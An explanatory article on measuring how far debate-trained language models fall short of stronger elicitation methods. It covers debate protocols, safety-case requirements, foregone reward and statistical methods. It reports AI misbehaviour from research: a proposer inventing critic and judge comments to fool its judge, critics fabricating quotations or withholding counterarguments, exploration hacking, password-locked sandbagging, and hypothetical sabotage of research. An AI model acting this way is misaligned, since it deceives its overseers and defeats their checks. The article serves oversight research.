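# Measuring the elicitation gap between debate-trained models and stronger elicitation methods

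## What is debate training, and what is an elicitation gap?

In debate training, copies of an AI model argue in front of a judge. One copy answers a question, another attacks the answer, and the judge, usually a weaker model or a person, picks the winner. Training then makes the model more likely to produce arguments like the winning one. Researchers hope the method will let people supervise models whose work they cannot check unaided. An elicitation gap is the difference between a debate-trained model's score on a set of tasks and the best score that other methods get from the same model.

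### One question, argued through

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran such debates on competition mathematics at Google DeepMind. In one debate, the problem was to find r + s, given that y = ¾x, xʸ = yˣ, and x + y is a fraction r/s in lowest terms.

The proposer, which the paper calls Alice, is the debater that gives an answer and defends it. Alice took logarithms of the second equation to get y ln x = x ln y, substituted ¾x for y, and solved for x = (4/3)⁴ = 256/81. Then y = 64/27 and x + y = 448/81, so the answer is 448 + 81 = 529, which is correct.

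The critic (Bob), whose job is to argue against the proposer's answer, had no error to point to here. It urged the judge to look closely at a side argument about the derivative of ln t / t, but named no mistake in it. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct. The judge was a smaller model, which the researchers had weakened further by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. It ruled for the proposer on the grounds that the objection did not affect the calculation.

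Then come the rewards. The researchers sample the judge's verdict eight times, and the proposer's reward r is the share of votes it wins. The critic gets 1 − r. If six votes of eight go to the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so whatever one debater gains the other loses. (Small penalties for overlong critiques and bad formatting come on top.)

Sometimes the critic finds a real error. In another debate, the proposer had to find the smallest value of a product of two sums. It worked out a lower bound for one of the sums and based its answer on that value. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that the sum can never reach the bound, because the cubic equation that should have three positive roots would then have only one real root. The judge worked through the algebra and ruled for the critic.

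For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained a proposer with a judge but no critic. One question was about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. Late in training, the proposer assumed that the last letter reaches the pile before any more typing happens, and arrived at 128. It then added invented comments from a critic who found no flaws and a judge who was satisfied. The real judge accepted this wrong answer. This is reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of solving the problem. The critic in debate training is meant to make this harder.

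### Why this is training

Debate training uses reinforcement learning to change a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that attempts like the well-rewarded ones become more probable. By contrast, having two copies of a finished chatbot argue leaves the model's weights unchanged.

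The DeepMind experiments use a single set of weights for both the proposer and the critic, with a different prompt for each. Roughly half of each batch of attempts trains the proposer and the other half trains the critic, while the judge's weights stay fixed. Each debater therefore trains against an opponent that is also learning, which is called self-play.

The reward influenced the critic's behaviour more than the prompt did. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and to object only to flaws that mattered. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it got no reward for agreeing that the proposer was right. Kenton and colleagues found the same nitpicking critic whether the prompt asked for honesty or for the strongest possible attack.

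After training, the model can respond to a user's question with the proposer's opening answer, without running the rest of the debate. This is why much of the research on debate training tracks the accuracy of those opening answers.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on human goals even when a task is too complicated for a human to judge directly. A second, equally strong system points out the flaws in the first system's answer, so the human only has to judge the argument. The method relies on an empirical bet that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

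Their basic version is more symmetrical than DeepMind's. Both debaters state an answer and take turns making short statements, then a human picks the winner. A debate follows one line of dispute until it reaches something small enough to check, rather than listing every argument on the subject.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a million. The judge can't count them, so Alice must also state the number below 500,000, which fixes her count for each half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks a half where it is. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge decides the debate by checking whether that number is prime.

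Irving and colleagues generalized this kind of example into a theorem. Without a debate, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computations can check a proposed answer to any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify once found. With a debate to watch, the same judge can handle PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. But the theorem assumes optimal play. In the prime-counting game, if Bob picks the wrong half, the judge won't detect the lie.

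Games like this have equilibria, states in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The 2018 paper expressed the hope that debaters at equilibrium would be about as strong as AI trained with no safety measures. Comparing debate training with other methods tests that hope.

The early evidence for debate was thin. In the paper's one experiment, the judge was a classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. This task is very different from judging arguments in words. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), that self-play is not guaranteed to reach optimal play and that debate might lose out to cheaper, less safe methods.

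### Other ways to get answers out of a model

Debate training rewards a model for persuading a judge. When the correct answers are already known, a model can be trained more directly with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program compares the model's final answer with the reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On the question above, the answer 529 gets a reward of 1 regardless of what any judge thinks of the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues used RLVR as an approximate ceiling for what debate could achieve.

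Fine-tuning is a broader term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for any adaptation of a model, after its initial training, by training on additional data. It can include reinforcement learning, but when people contrast it with debate training, they usually mean simply training the model to reproduce correct answers.

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights. The model produces n outputs for the same question, say 16, and a scorer rates them and keeps only the best one. The quality of the chosen output depends heavily on the scorer, which might be an answer key or the same weak judge that the debaters face.

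Scaffolding also doesn't change the model's weights. It consists of the prompts, tools and control code around a model. For a maths problem, a scaffold might include a Python interpreter for the arithmetic and a loop that sends each draft back to the model for checking.

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, treats it as a routine part of that work. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting, tools, choosing the best of several responses, agent scaffolds, and setups in which several copies of a model criticise or debate one another. These setups use debate after a model has been trained, so debate can appear on either side of a comparison between debate-trained models and stronger elicitation methods. AISI also cites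 research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. If that is roughly right, a score from a plain prompt can greatly understate what a model can do.

### What a model can do, and what it does when asked

A model's reply to a single, plainly worded question shows what the model does, but not necessarily what it can do. The two may differ for mundane reasons. For example, the DeepMind grader takes the last answer the model has put in a box, so a model that solves the problem but doesn't box its answer gets no credit.

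*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes skills from propensities but acknowledges that the distinction is hard to make precise. For practical purposes, it defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on the score particular models will achieve. Such a bound is much harder to establish than a score, because it requires a serious attempt to make the model succeed, not just evidence that it failed.

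A model can also be deliberately trained to score below its ability. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it. On multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques recovered the ability, but activation steering, which alters the signals inside the model while it runs, did not. Because these models were trained to hide the ability, the experiment is not evidence that debate-trained models do the same. It does show that a model can score low on a task it is able to do, and that one elicitation method may miss an ability that another finds.

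Limiting how many parameters are trained can help show whether a method elicited an existing ability or taught a new one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the model before fine-tuning and the fully fine-tuned version. Training somewhere between thousands and tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95%. A hundred parameters cannot hold much new mathematics, so most of the improvement from training that few probably came from abilities the model already had. Improvement from full fine-tuning or a long run of RLVR doesn't support the same conclusion, because either method may teach new abilities while eliciting existing ones.

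### The elicitation gap

Now suppose, to make up an example, that a model scores 70% on a set of maths questions after debate training. Researchers fine-tune the same model on correct answers, and it scores 76%. The elicitation gap is 6 percentage points. In general,

elicitation gap = best score from stronger methods − score after debate training.

If the researchers also try best-of-n sampling and it reaches 73%, the gap is still 6 points, because it is measured against the best method only. If somebody later finds a scaffold that reaches 79%, the gap becomes 9 points, even though the debaters haven't changed. The reliability of a measured gap therefore depends on how much effort went into the stronger methods, and more effort can widen the gap.

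"The same model" is also ambiguous. It can mean the shared starting weights, before debate training or any other elicitation method. The 76% then comes from a separate copy of those weights, trained with a different method. The DeepMind comparison is of this type, since every run, including RLVR, starts from one initial model. The phrase can also mean the debate-trained weights themselves, in which case the gap is how much the model that scored 70% improves with further fine-tuning.

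The two readings can give different numbers. Suppose the sibling reaches 76%, while the same fine-tuning raises the debate-trained model only from 70% to 72%. The gap is 6 points on the first reading and 2 on the second. The sibling may have learned things that the debaters never learned, in which case the larger gap reflects the difference between the two training routes more than any ability the debaters had but didn't use. Fine-tuning the debate-trained weights gives a better estimate of what the debaters could already do, though some of that improvement may also be new learning.

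The elicitation gap matters because some arguments for the safety of debate-trained systems assume that the debaters play near their full strength. The 6-point gap may be evidence against that assumption, but it could also reflect a difference in training. The fine-tuned model learned from an answer key, while the debaters learned from the votes of a judge weaker than themselves. A proposer could do everything that such a judge rewards and still get fewer answers right. The score also counts only the proposer's answers, so it measures the critic's efforts at best indirectly. It is therefore unclear whether debaters were arguing below their strength when stronger methods get more out of a model than debate training did.

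## Why does a debate-based safety case need debaters at full strength?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at AISI (2025) outlined such an argument for a model trained by debate. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence it needs does not exist yet. The argument works only if the debaters have learned to play almost as well as they can.

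### An AI researcher inside a company

In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for its own research. One copy of the model advises staff and cannot run code. Another copy, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, such as how to make a model forget selected knowledge. The agent runs experiments for about 12 hours, doing work that would take a person a week or two, and returns something like a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre.

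The agent could sabotage the research by faking data or designing misleading experiments, and the staff might not notice. The company therefore trains it by debate, with a simulated human judge picking the winners. Buhl and colleagues say the company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with any other policy.
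2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in deployment, because the debates and the retraining continue while the agent works.
4. At that error rate the agent cannot cause unacceptable harm, because effective sabotage would take more bad actions than it could get past the debates.

The estimate of harm uses the error rate in deployment, which starts from the error rate at equilibrium. The equilibrium rate applies only if the debaters reached equilibrium in training.

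### Has training reached equilibrium?

A policy is everything a debater would do in every possible debate. An equilibrium in the sketch is a pair of policies, so a critic can lose one debate through bad luck and still be at equilibrium. To show that training ended at an equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues first ask whether suitable debaters exist. The 2018 theorem does not settle this, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Buhl and colleagues would instead want a mathematical proof that there is an equilibrium in which the critic needs only modestly more computation than the proposer (a polynomial factor).

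*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proves something close to this for a particular set of debate rules. For any proposer, the proof constructs a critic of limited size that does well against that proposer. But the construction needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could carry it out in practice. The proof shows that a good critic exists, but not how training would find one.

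The company must also show that training has converged. Buhl and colleagues would accept diminishing returns from further training as evidence, together with a check that the outputs look reasonable. Kenton and colleagues collected evidence of this kind at DeepMind by matching debaters against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The proposer kept improving until about 40% of the way through the run and the critic until about 25%. Neither improved consistently after those points.

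A plateau like this suggests a local equilibrium, where small changes to a debater's weights no longer help. The safety case needs a global one, where switching to a completely different policy wouldn't help much either. For example, a critic that has learned to nitpick might not benefit from nitpicking slightly differently, but it might still do much better if it checked the algebra instead.

Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence that ordinary training can find a global equilibrium in realistic time. Efficient algorithms exist for leader-follower games small enough to write out as a table of payoffs, but debate is far too big for that. A model may also have learned things from experience that would take an enormous tree of arguments to defend.

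Even if training can find the global equilibrium, it might get stuck somewhere else, and Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence against that. Their main worry, which they describe as mostly a hunch, is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids well-rewarded behaviour during training so that training doesn't reinforce it. For example, a critic might hide a strong counterargument from people by never using it. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries, so this critic's reward would level off just as it would if the critic had nothing left to learn.

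The sketch therefore calls for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. Buhl and colleagues list some possible tests but do not know how to get a robust guarantee. They call this "a major gap" and do not think anyone can make a strong safety argument from the sketch with current techniques.

In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the plans of AISI's alignment team, Pfau discussed finding training algorithms that come with theoretical evidence against exploration hacking, and said "we're pretty far from such results". UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, includes finding a debate protocol that provably prevents exploration hacking.

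Buhl and colleagues are still optimistic about this line of research because the problem is fairly well defined. Researchers would need to show that the model isn't giving up much reward, which doesn't require deciding what counts as scheming.

### Why wrong answers get through

The claim about error rates only covers debaters at equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues describe an imaginary computation, M, that would write out every possible argument and counterargument, then have simulated human judges rule on every line of dispute. They hypothesise that M would mostly reach true conclusions, but running it would take far too much computation. A real debate follows one line of dispute, so its result matches M's only if the debaters choose their arguments well. Buhl and colleagues borrow an analogy with Go from the 2018 paper. One game between strong players explores only a tiny part of the game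 but is still good evidence about which of them is better, whereas the result is very weak evidence if one player keeps passing.

Suppose the company's agent reports that a new training method improves accuracy by five points. The improvement is an artefact, because the test questions had leaked into the training data. The critic has read the code and could point this out, but complains about the small number of runs instead. The judge finds that objection minor and rules for the proposer, so training rewards a false result. These debaters aren't at equilibrium, so the claim that debaters at equilibrium rarely give wrong answers doesn't apply to them, though it may still be true.

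UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes the same failure in general terms. A debater can find a counterargument that exposes a flaw but avoids doing so, and the debate reaches the wrong conclusion. This can happen even if every policy that earns the maximum reward is safe, so improving the rules of debate to make honesty earn the most reward does not solve the problem by itself.

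### Foregone reward

The reward that a debater gives up can be defined exactly. Let u(A, B) be the critic's average reward when a proposer with policy A debates a critic with policy B. As in the DeepMind experiments, the two rewards add up to 1 (ignoring penalties), so the proposer gets 1 − u(A, B). Then

critic's foregone reward = [max over B′ of u(A, B′)] − u(A, B)

proposer's foregone reward = u(A, B) − [min over A′ of u(A′, B)].

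The critic's foregone reward is the most reward any critic could earn against the current proposer, minus what the current critic earns. The proposer's foregone reward is defined the same way, against the current critic. The pair is in an α-approximate equilibrium if neither debater's foregone reward is more than α.

For example, suppose the critic earns 0.30 on average, the best possible critic would earn 0.45 against the same proposer, and the best possible proposer would hold the current critic to 0.25. The critic's foregone reward is 0.15 and the proposer's is 0.05, for a total of 0.20. That total equals 0.45 − 0.25, because the critic's current reward of 0.30 cancels out. An even score between two debaters does not show whether both are playing well or both badly.

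DeepMind's cross-play gives a little more information because it tries other opponents, but they all come from the same training run. If a later critic beats the current proposer more often than the current critic does, the difference in win rate is a lower bound on the reward the current critic is missing. Even if no later critic does better, there may be a better critic that training never found.

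"Any critic" also needs a limit on computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a proposer who falsely claims that a huge number has no factors. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range is empty. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number has factors, but finding one could take any computer too long. Under the older rules for recursive debate, the critic has to pick the range that contains a factor, so it will probably lose. A critic with unlimited computing power would win, but no feasible critic would do much better. If the definition covers only feasible critics, foregone reward is therefore close to zero even though the false claim still wins. This is called an obfuscated argument, and it shows that low foregone reward is not enough unless the rules also favour true answers.

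Prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind, is meant to handle such arguments. The proposer breaks its answer into subclaims, and the critic gives a probability for each one. The proposer then chooses a subclaim to pursue and bets on whether the critic's probability is too high or too low. If neither debater can find the flaw, the critic can give moderate probabilities that the proposer can't reliably bet against.

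For this protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how foregone reward affects the error rate (a July 2026 revision corrected an error in their main theorem). They assume that the proposer can answer its own subclaims and that small errors in those subclaims rarely change the conclusion. An honest proposer can then count on a certain average reward, which we can call h. Their proof gives

share of wrong answers ≤ 3ε + 2α/h,

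where ε is a small allowance for questions on which the assumptions fail and for the critic's limited computing power. If each debater's foregone reward could be as much as 1% of h, this adds 2 percentage points to the bound. At 10% it adds 20 points, and at 50% the bound is useless, because it allows every answer to be wrong. One α in the formula comes from the proposer and the other from the critic, so perfect play by the proposer would remove only half of the extra error.

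Their definition of equilibrium is slightly stricter than the one above because it requires the critic to respond well to any proposer, not only the current one. They therefore recommend updating the critic several times for every update to the proposer, so that the proposer always learns against a strong opponent. DeepMind's even split between the two roles does not give the critic these extra updates.

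### Four combinations

The elicitation gap depends on an answer key, while foregone reward depends on the judge's verdicts, so either can be large when the other is small.

**A small gap with low foregone reward** is the desired result for the safety case. In the prime-counting game from the 2018 paper, a proposer that always counts correctly cannot become more accurate. If the critic would also pick the miscounted half whenever there was one, neither debater could win more by playing differently.

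**Large gap, low foregone reward.** The model may have a skill that the judge can't recognise. Suppose the company's agent can often predict that an experiment will fail, but can't explain why in a way that convinces the judge. Fine-tuning on the results of past experiments would elicit this ability, but debate training wouldn't, because a correct prediction earns no reward without a convincing argument. The debaters already get nearly all the available reward, and the accuracy gap comes from the judge's limitations.

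Kenton and colleagues found signs of this in their critic. They froze a set of the proposer's solutions and used the answer key to train the critic on them in two ways. The critic learned to label solutions right or wrong accurately, but it improved only slowly when trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or its feedback was too noisy. If no critic could have persuaded this judge, the critic was giving up little reward despite its hidden skill at labelling solutions. But a much more persuasive critic may exist that training was slow to find, in which case the critic was giving up a lot of reward. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

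Low foregone reward can also be a bad sign. In early DeepMind runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost all problems because the judge favoured long answers. A critic that wins nearly every debate has almost no reward left to gain, even if its objections are false. Buhl and colleagues similarly argue that exploration guarantees are much less useful if the reward is bad, because more exploration may then just find better ways to exploit it.

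The elicitation gap can be small even when foregone reward is high, as with a model that is good at solving problems but withholds criticisms. Such a model might answer 76 of 100 questions correctly as the proposer. If no other elicitation method does better, the gap is zero. As the critic, it wins only 6 debates, all of them over the 24 wrong answers, but it would win 18 if it raised every flaw it could find. Its foregone reward is therefore 0.12.

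The company in the safety case has no answer key for its research papers, so it depends on the critic to expose false results, and this critic misses 12 that it could have caught. On a maths test these misses might not matter much, because the answer key would reveal the 24 errors anyway.

A debater can have high foregone reward without hiding anything. When DeepMind trained a proposer without a critic, its reward kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall. At its most accurate, the proposer was forgoing reward that it later got by fooling the judge, so in this case the foregone reward was a reason to distrust the judge.

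Kenton and colleagues deliberately created something like a large elicitation gap with high foregone reward by telling the proposer in its prompt to give wrong answers. Its accuracy was very low at the start of training, although the model could do much better. Training then raised its accuracy to about the same peak as in the ordinary debate runs, and the model ended up ignoring the prompt. The researchers think that solving the problem was the easier way to win. They describe this as a fairly mild test, and a model with a learned tendency to hold back might be harder to correct.

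### What the gap can stand in for

We can use the gap to estimate how much reward the proposer is missing if the judge tends to reward correct answers more than wrong ones. Suppose the proposer receives an average reward of 0.9 for correct answers and 0.4 for wrong ones. Getting another 6 questions in 100 right would then increase its average reward per debate by about 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03. This estimate is rough because answers to the newly solved questions may be harder to defend than the others. If the judge gives correct and wrong answers the same reward, a gap of 6 points doesn't imply any missed reward.

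Researchers can avoid the estimate by running debates with the fine-tuned model as the proposer against the current critic. If it earns more reward than the debate-trained proposer did, the difference is a lower bound on the reward the debate-trained proposer missed. If it doesn't, the judge may not reward the extra accuracy, or the fine-tuned model may be bad at defending its answers.

None of this measures the critic's strength, because the same model can be a strong solver and a weak or unwilling critic. Measuring the critic's foregone reward requires keeping the proposer fixed and looking for a critic that wins more often against it, for instance by training the current critic further. Any improvement is again only a lower bound on the foregone reward. If there is no improvement, the critic may have been at full strength, or it may have avoided its best arguments in the test as it did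 in training.

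## How is the gap measured?

Researchers can measure an elicitation gap in six steps:

1. Fix the starting model by saving one copy of its weights.
2. Choose tasks that have reliable answers and leave the model room to improve.
3. Divide the questions into a training set, a development set for choosing prompts and settings, and a test set that nobody touches until the end.
4. Train the model by debate, without giving the answer key to the debaters or the judge.
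5. Apply the stronger methods, which may use the answer key to the training questions.
6. Score every version of the model on the test set with the same grader.

Many popular test sets are unsuitable for measuring the gap. *When does debate help a weak judge?* dropped BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math because their reference answers were poor. On ZebraLogic, ARC AGI, Knights and Knaves and HumanEval+, its models already scored about as high as the labels allowed. No method can improve a score that is already at its maximum, and wrong reference answers shrink the measured differences between methods. If 10% of the answer key is wrong and no model reproduces those mistakes, a true gap of 6 points is measured as 5.4.

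The DeepMind problems left more room for improvement. The judge model solved 66.7% of the held-out problems when answering them itself. The debaters started slightly below that, and training the same starting model with RLVR raised its accuracy to about 77%.

Scoring on held-out questions matters more for RLVR than for debate. Kenton and colleagues found a much larger difference between training and validation reward under RLVR than under an AI judge, so scores on the training questions would exaggerate the gap. When they cut the training set to a fifth of its size, RLVR learned the training questions faster but did worse on the held-out ones. A small training set therefore lowers the RLVR ceiling, which may make the gap look smaller than it would with more data.

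AISI's elicitation protocol also calls for a pilot study and an early decision about the type of analysis. A pilot shows how often two versions of the model disagree, which determines how many test questions the researchers need.

### Parallel arms and sequential elicitation

In a parallel design, debate training and each stronger method start from separate copies of the same weights. In a sequential design, the stronger methods start from the debate-trained weights. The choice matters most for fine-tuning and RLVR, which change the weights. The table shows the made-up example from earlier, with an assumed score of 62% for the starting model:

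| | Before fine-tuning on answers | After fine-tuning on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 62% | 76% |
| Debate-trained weights | 70% | 72% |

The parallel gap (76 − 70 = 6 points) is what debate training failed to teach or bring out. The sequential gap (72 − 70 = 2 points) estimates how much ability the debate-trained model has but doesn't show. In the table, the same fine-tuning took the starting weights to 76% but the debate-trained weights only to 72%. Debate training may have made the model harder to fine-tune, in which case the 2-point estimate is too low. Fine-tuning for longer would help show whether the debate-trained model can gain the other 4 points.

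Kenton and colleagues used a parallel design throughout, so even the critic they trained with the answer key started from the initial model rather than the debate-trained critic. Its success at labelling solutions therefore doesn't show how much of that skill the debate-trained critic already had.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) provides a precedent for sequential elicitation. The researchers hid models' abilities behind a password, as in *The Elicitation Game*, then retrained the models to recover those abilities without the password. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough, even when they covered only a narrow domain. Reinforcement learning also often worked, but less reliably.

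This suggests a way to limit new learning in the sequential design. Researchers could fine-tune the debate-trained model on a few dozen algebra solutions and test it on geometry. Those solutions can't teach much geometry, so a sudden improvement in geometry would probably come from an ability the model already had. If nothing improves, the evidence is weaker, since hidden abilities that arise naturally may be harder to recover than ones researchers locked with a password.

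### Matching the budgets

A gap can come from the methods themselves or from the resources each method received. Training compute is hard to match because one debate needs a solution, a critique and eight verdicts from the judge, while RLVR needs a solution and a check of the final answer that takes little compute. If both methods get equal compute, the debate-trained proposer gets fewer updates and the gap looks larger. Matching the number of updates instead means that debate training uses more compute, which the gap doesn't reflect. Researchers can report the gap both ways.

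In DeepMind's experiments, only half of each debate batch trained the proposer, and the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) was a quarter of the usual one. A comparison early in training would therefore have exaggerated the gap. Kenton and colleagues instead compared peak accuracies, which removes most of this bias if the smaller batch only slows training without lowering the peak.

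Giving each role half a batch may also lower the proposer's final accuracy. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to train models on maths problems with checkable answers. Runs with small batches often looked better at first but levelled off at a lower score than runs with large batches. If debate training behaves the same way, a bigger batch could close part of the gap.

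Output length has a similar effect. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit from about 14,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 32,000, the model improved more slowly but ended up performing better. A higher limit for the RLVR arm would therefore narrow the gap in a short experiment and widen it in a long one. Token use also needs to be matched at test time. Best-of-16 sampling generates sixteen solutions, so a fair comparison lets the debate-trained model generate sixteen too and submit its most common answer.

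The DeepMind prompts told the proposer not to write code. If a scaffold gives the starting model a Python interpreter, the gap includes whatever the interpreter adds. Researchers can measure that contribution by giving the debate-trained model the same interpreter.

Prompts can bias the result in either direction. Someone who tries fifty prompts on the fine-tuned model and one on the debate-trained model will probably overestimate the gap. DeepMind also trained its proposer with an unusual prompt, warning it that an opponent would look for errors and that the judge might be less capable than the proposer. The proposer may do worse with a plain prompt that wasn't used in training. Evaluators should test each model with its own training prompt and the same number of alternatives, then use the prompt that works best for that model on the development set.

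Equal budgets make sense for finding out which training method is better. For a safety case, the aim is to find any ability that the debaters left unused, so it can be better to give the stronger methods a larger budget. A small gap is then more convincing evidence that the debaters left little unused. If the gap is large, it may only reflect the extra resources, and the researchers would have to repeat the comparison with matched budgets.

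### Separate scores for the proposer and the critic

The proposer's score is the accuracy of its opening answers. The critic needs a separate test in which every version reads the same set of correct and incorrect solutions. If each critic faced its own training partner instead, a critic with a better partner would have fewer and subtler errors to find.

The critic should get credit for naming an error that makes the answer wrong. An answer key shows that a solution is wrong but not where, so people have to mark the errors first or plant errors in correct solutions. Planting errors takes less work, but planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own. Asking the critic only whether each solution is right, as Kenton and colleagues did, takes even less work. But a critic can answer that by solving the problem again and comparing results, without finding the mistake.

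Winning debates is a poor measure of how well a critic finds errors. With the weakened DeepMind judge, which was easily swayed, the critic routinely made up quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question.

False alarms count as well, since a critic that objects to everything will catch many errors. Suppose a critic reads 100 wrong solutions and 100 correct ones. It names a real error in 60 of the wrong ones and objects to 20 of the correct ones. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues used to score their judge, combines these numbers:

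(60 × 80 − 20 × 40) / √(80 × 120 × 100 × 100) = 0.41.

A perfect critic scores 1, and a critic whose objections are unrelated to the errors scores about 0. If a fine-tuned critic finds 75 of the errors with the same 20 false alarms, the elicitation gap is 15 points in errors found. For a sequential version, researchers can simply ask the debate-trained model to grade the same solutions, with no opponent and no judge. Any errors the model reports as a grader but leaves out as a critic are ones it could have raised.

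### Points, shares and the cost of catching up

The simplest way to report the gap is in percentage points. At DeepMind, debate training peaked at 74.7% accuracy and RLVR at 77.3%, a gap of 2.6 points, or 26 extra wrong answers per thousand. This form is the most useful for a safety argument about error rates, but it doesn't show whether 2.6 points is a lot compared with what training can achieve on these problems.

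Performance gap recovered puts the debate score on a scale between a floor and a ceiling:

performance gap recovered = (debate score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits the measure to Burns and colleagues (2023), who trained strong models on a weaker model's labels. They used the weak model's score as the floor and the strong model's score after fine-tuning on correct answers as the ceiling. Kenton and colleagues used a different floor, the 72.6% peak of the proposer trained with a judge but no critic, which gives (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%. With the judge's 66.7% as the floor, which is closer to the original definition, the same runs give 76%. Percentages from different papers are therefore comparable only if the floors match.

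The measure is also unstable when the floor and ceiling are close. If DeepMind's debate score had been one point lower, the share recovered would have dropped from 45% to 24%. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) raises this concern about a test with 500 questions and repeats the test with about 5,000. The floor moved from 11.4% to 9.3% and the ceiling from 19.6% to 20.1%. These small changes increased the distance between floor and ceiling by almost a third. The paper still concludes that the smaller test was reliable enough, because its method did well on both.

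Researchers can also measure the gap by how much additional training or sampling would close it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement as the additional training compute needed to match it. For debate, this would be the extra debate training the model needs to match the stronger method's score. Researchers can instead report the smallest n at which best-of-n sampling from the debate-trained model matches that score.

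Estimating the extra training requires a curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted

score after compute C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total improvement, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose debate training starts at 60% and has a ceiling of 78%, with B = 1 and C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 75% after 5,000 GPU-hours but needs 35,000 to reach 77.5%, so closing a gap of 2.5 points takes seven times the compute.

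That answer depends heavily on the ceiling, A. If A is 80% and the other numbers stay the same, the increase is only slightly more than twofold. If A is 76%, no amount of debate training is enough. Khatri and colleagues repeated one of their training runs three times and estimated a margin of error of ±2 points for the fitted ceiling, so an uncertainty of this size is realistic.

The shape of the curve is uncertain too. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), most training runs end long before the plateau appears, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits the data about as well. A straight line has no ceiling, so it always predicts that debate training will catch up eventually. In the paper, extrapolation in mathematics was highly reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but a sevenfold estimate goes far beyond that.

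### Sampling error

A model's score on 1,000 questions would change if the researchers drew another 1,000. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for this uncertainty. Suppose two models each score near 75%. The standard error of one score is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000) = 1.37 points.

If the models answer separate random samples of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(1.37² + 1.37²) = 1.94 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 times that, or about ±3.8 points, so a measured gap of 2.6 points could easily be due to chance.

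Now let both models answer the same 1,000 questions and suppose that they get different results on 10% of them. The stronger method is right on 63 of these 100 questions and debate training on 37, so the gap is still 2.6 points. The 900 questions on which both are right or both are wrong no longer add noise. The standard error falls to

√((0.10 − 0.026²) / 1,000) = 1.0 point,

and the interval to about ±2 points. The gap is now distinguishable from zero, though it could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 4.6 points. If the models disagreed on 20% of the questions instead, the interval would widen to about ±2.8 and include zero again.

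Researchers can use the disagreement rate from a pilot to estimate how many questions the test needs. If the two models disagree on 10% of questions, Miller's formula gives about 1,150 shared questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.6 points. If each model answered a separate set of questions, each set would need about 4,350.

### Repeated attempts

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question differently on each attempt. Scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models (*evalci*, 2026). Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two attempts per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More attempts could never cut it by more than two thirds in this example,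 because the remaining variance comes from which questions were chosen.

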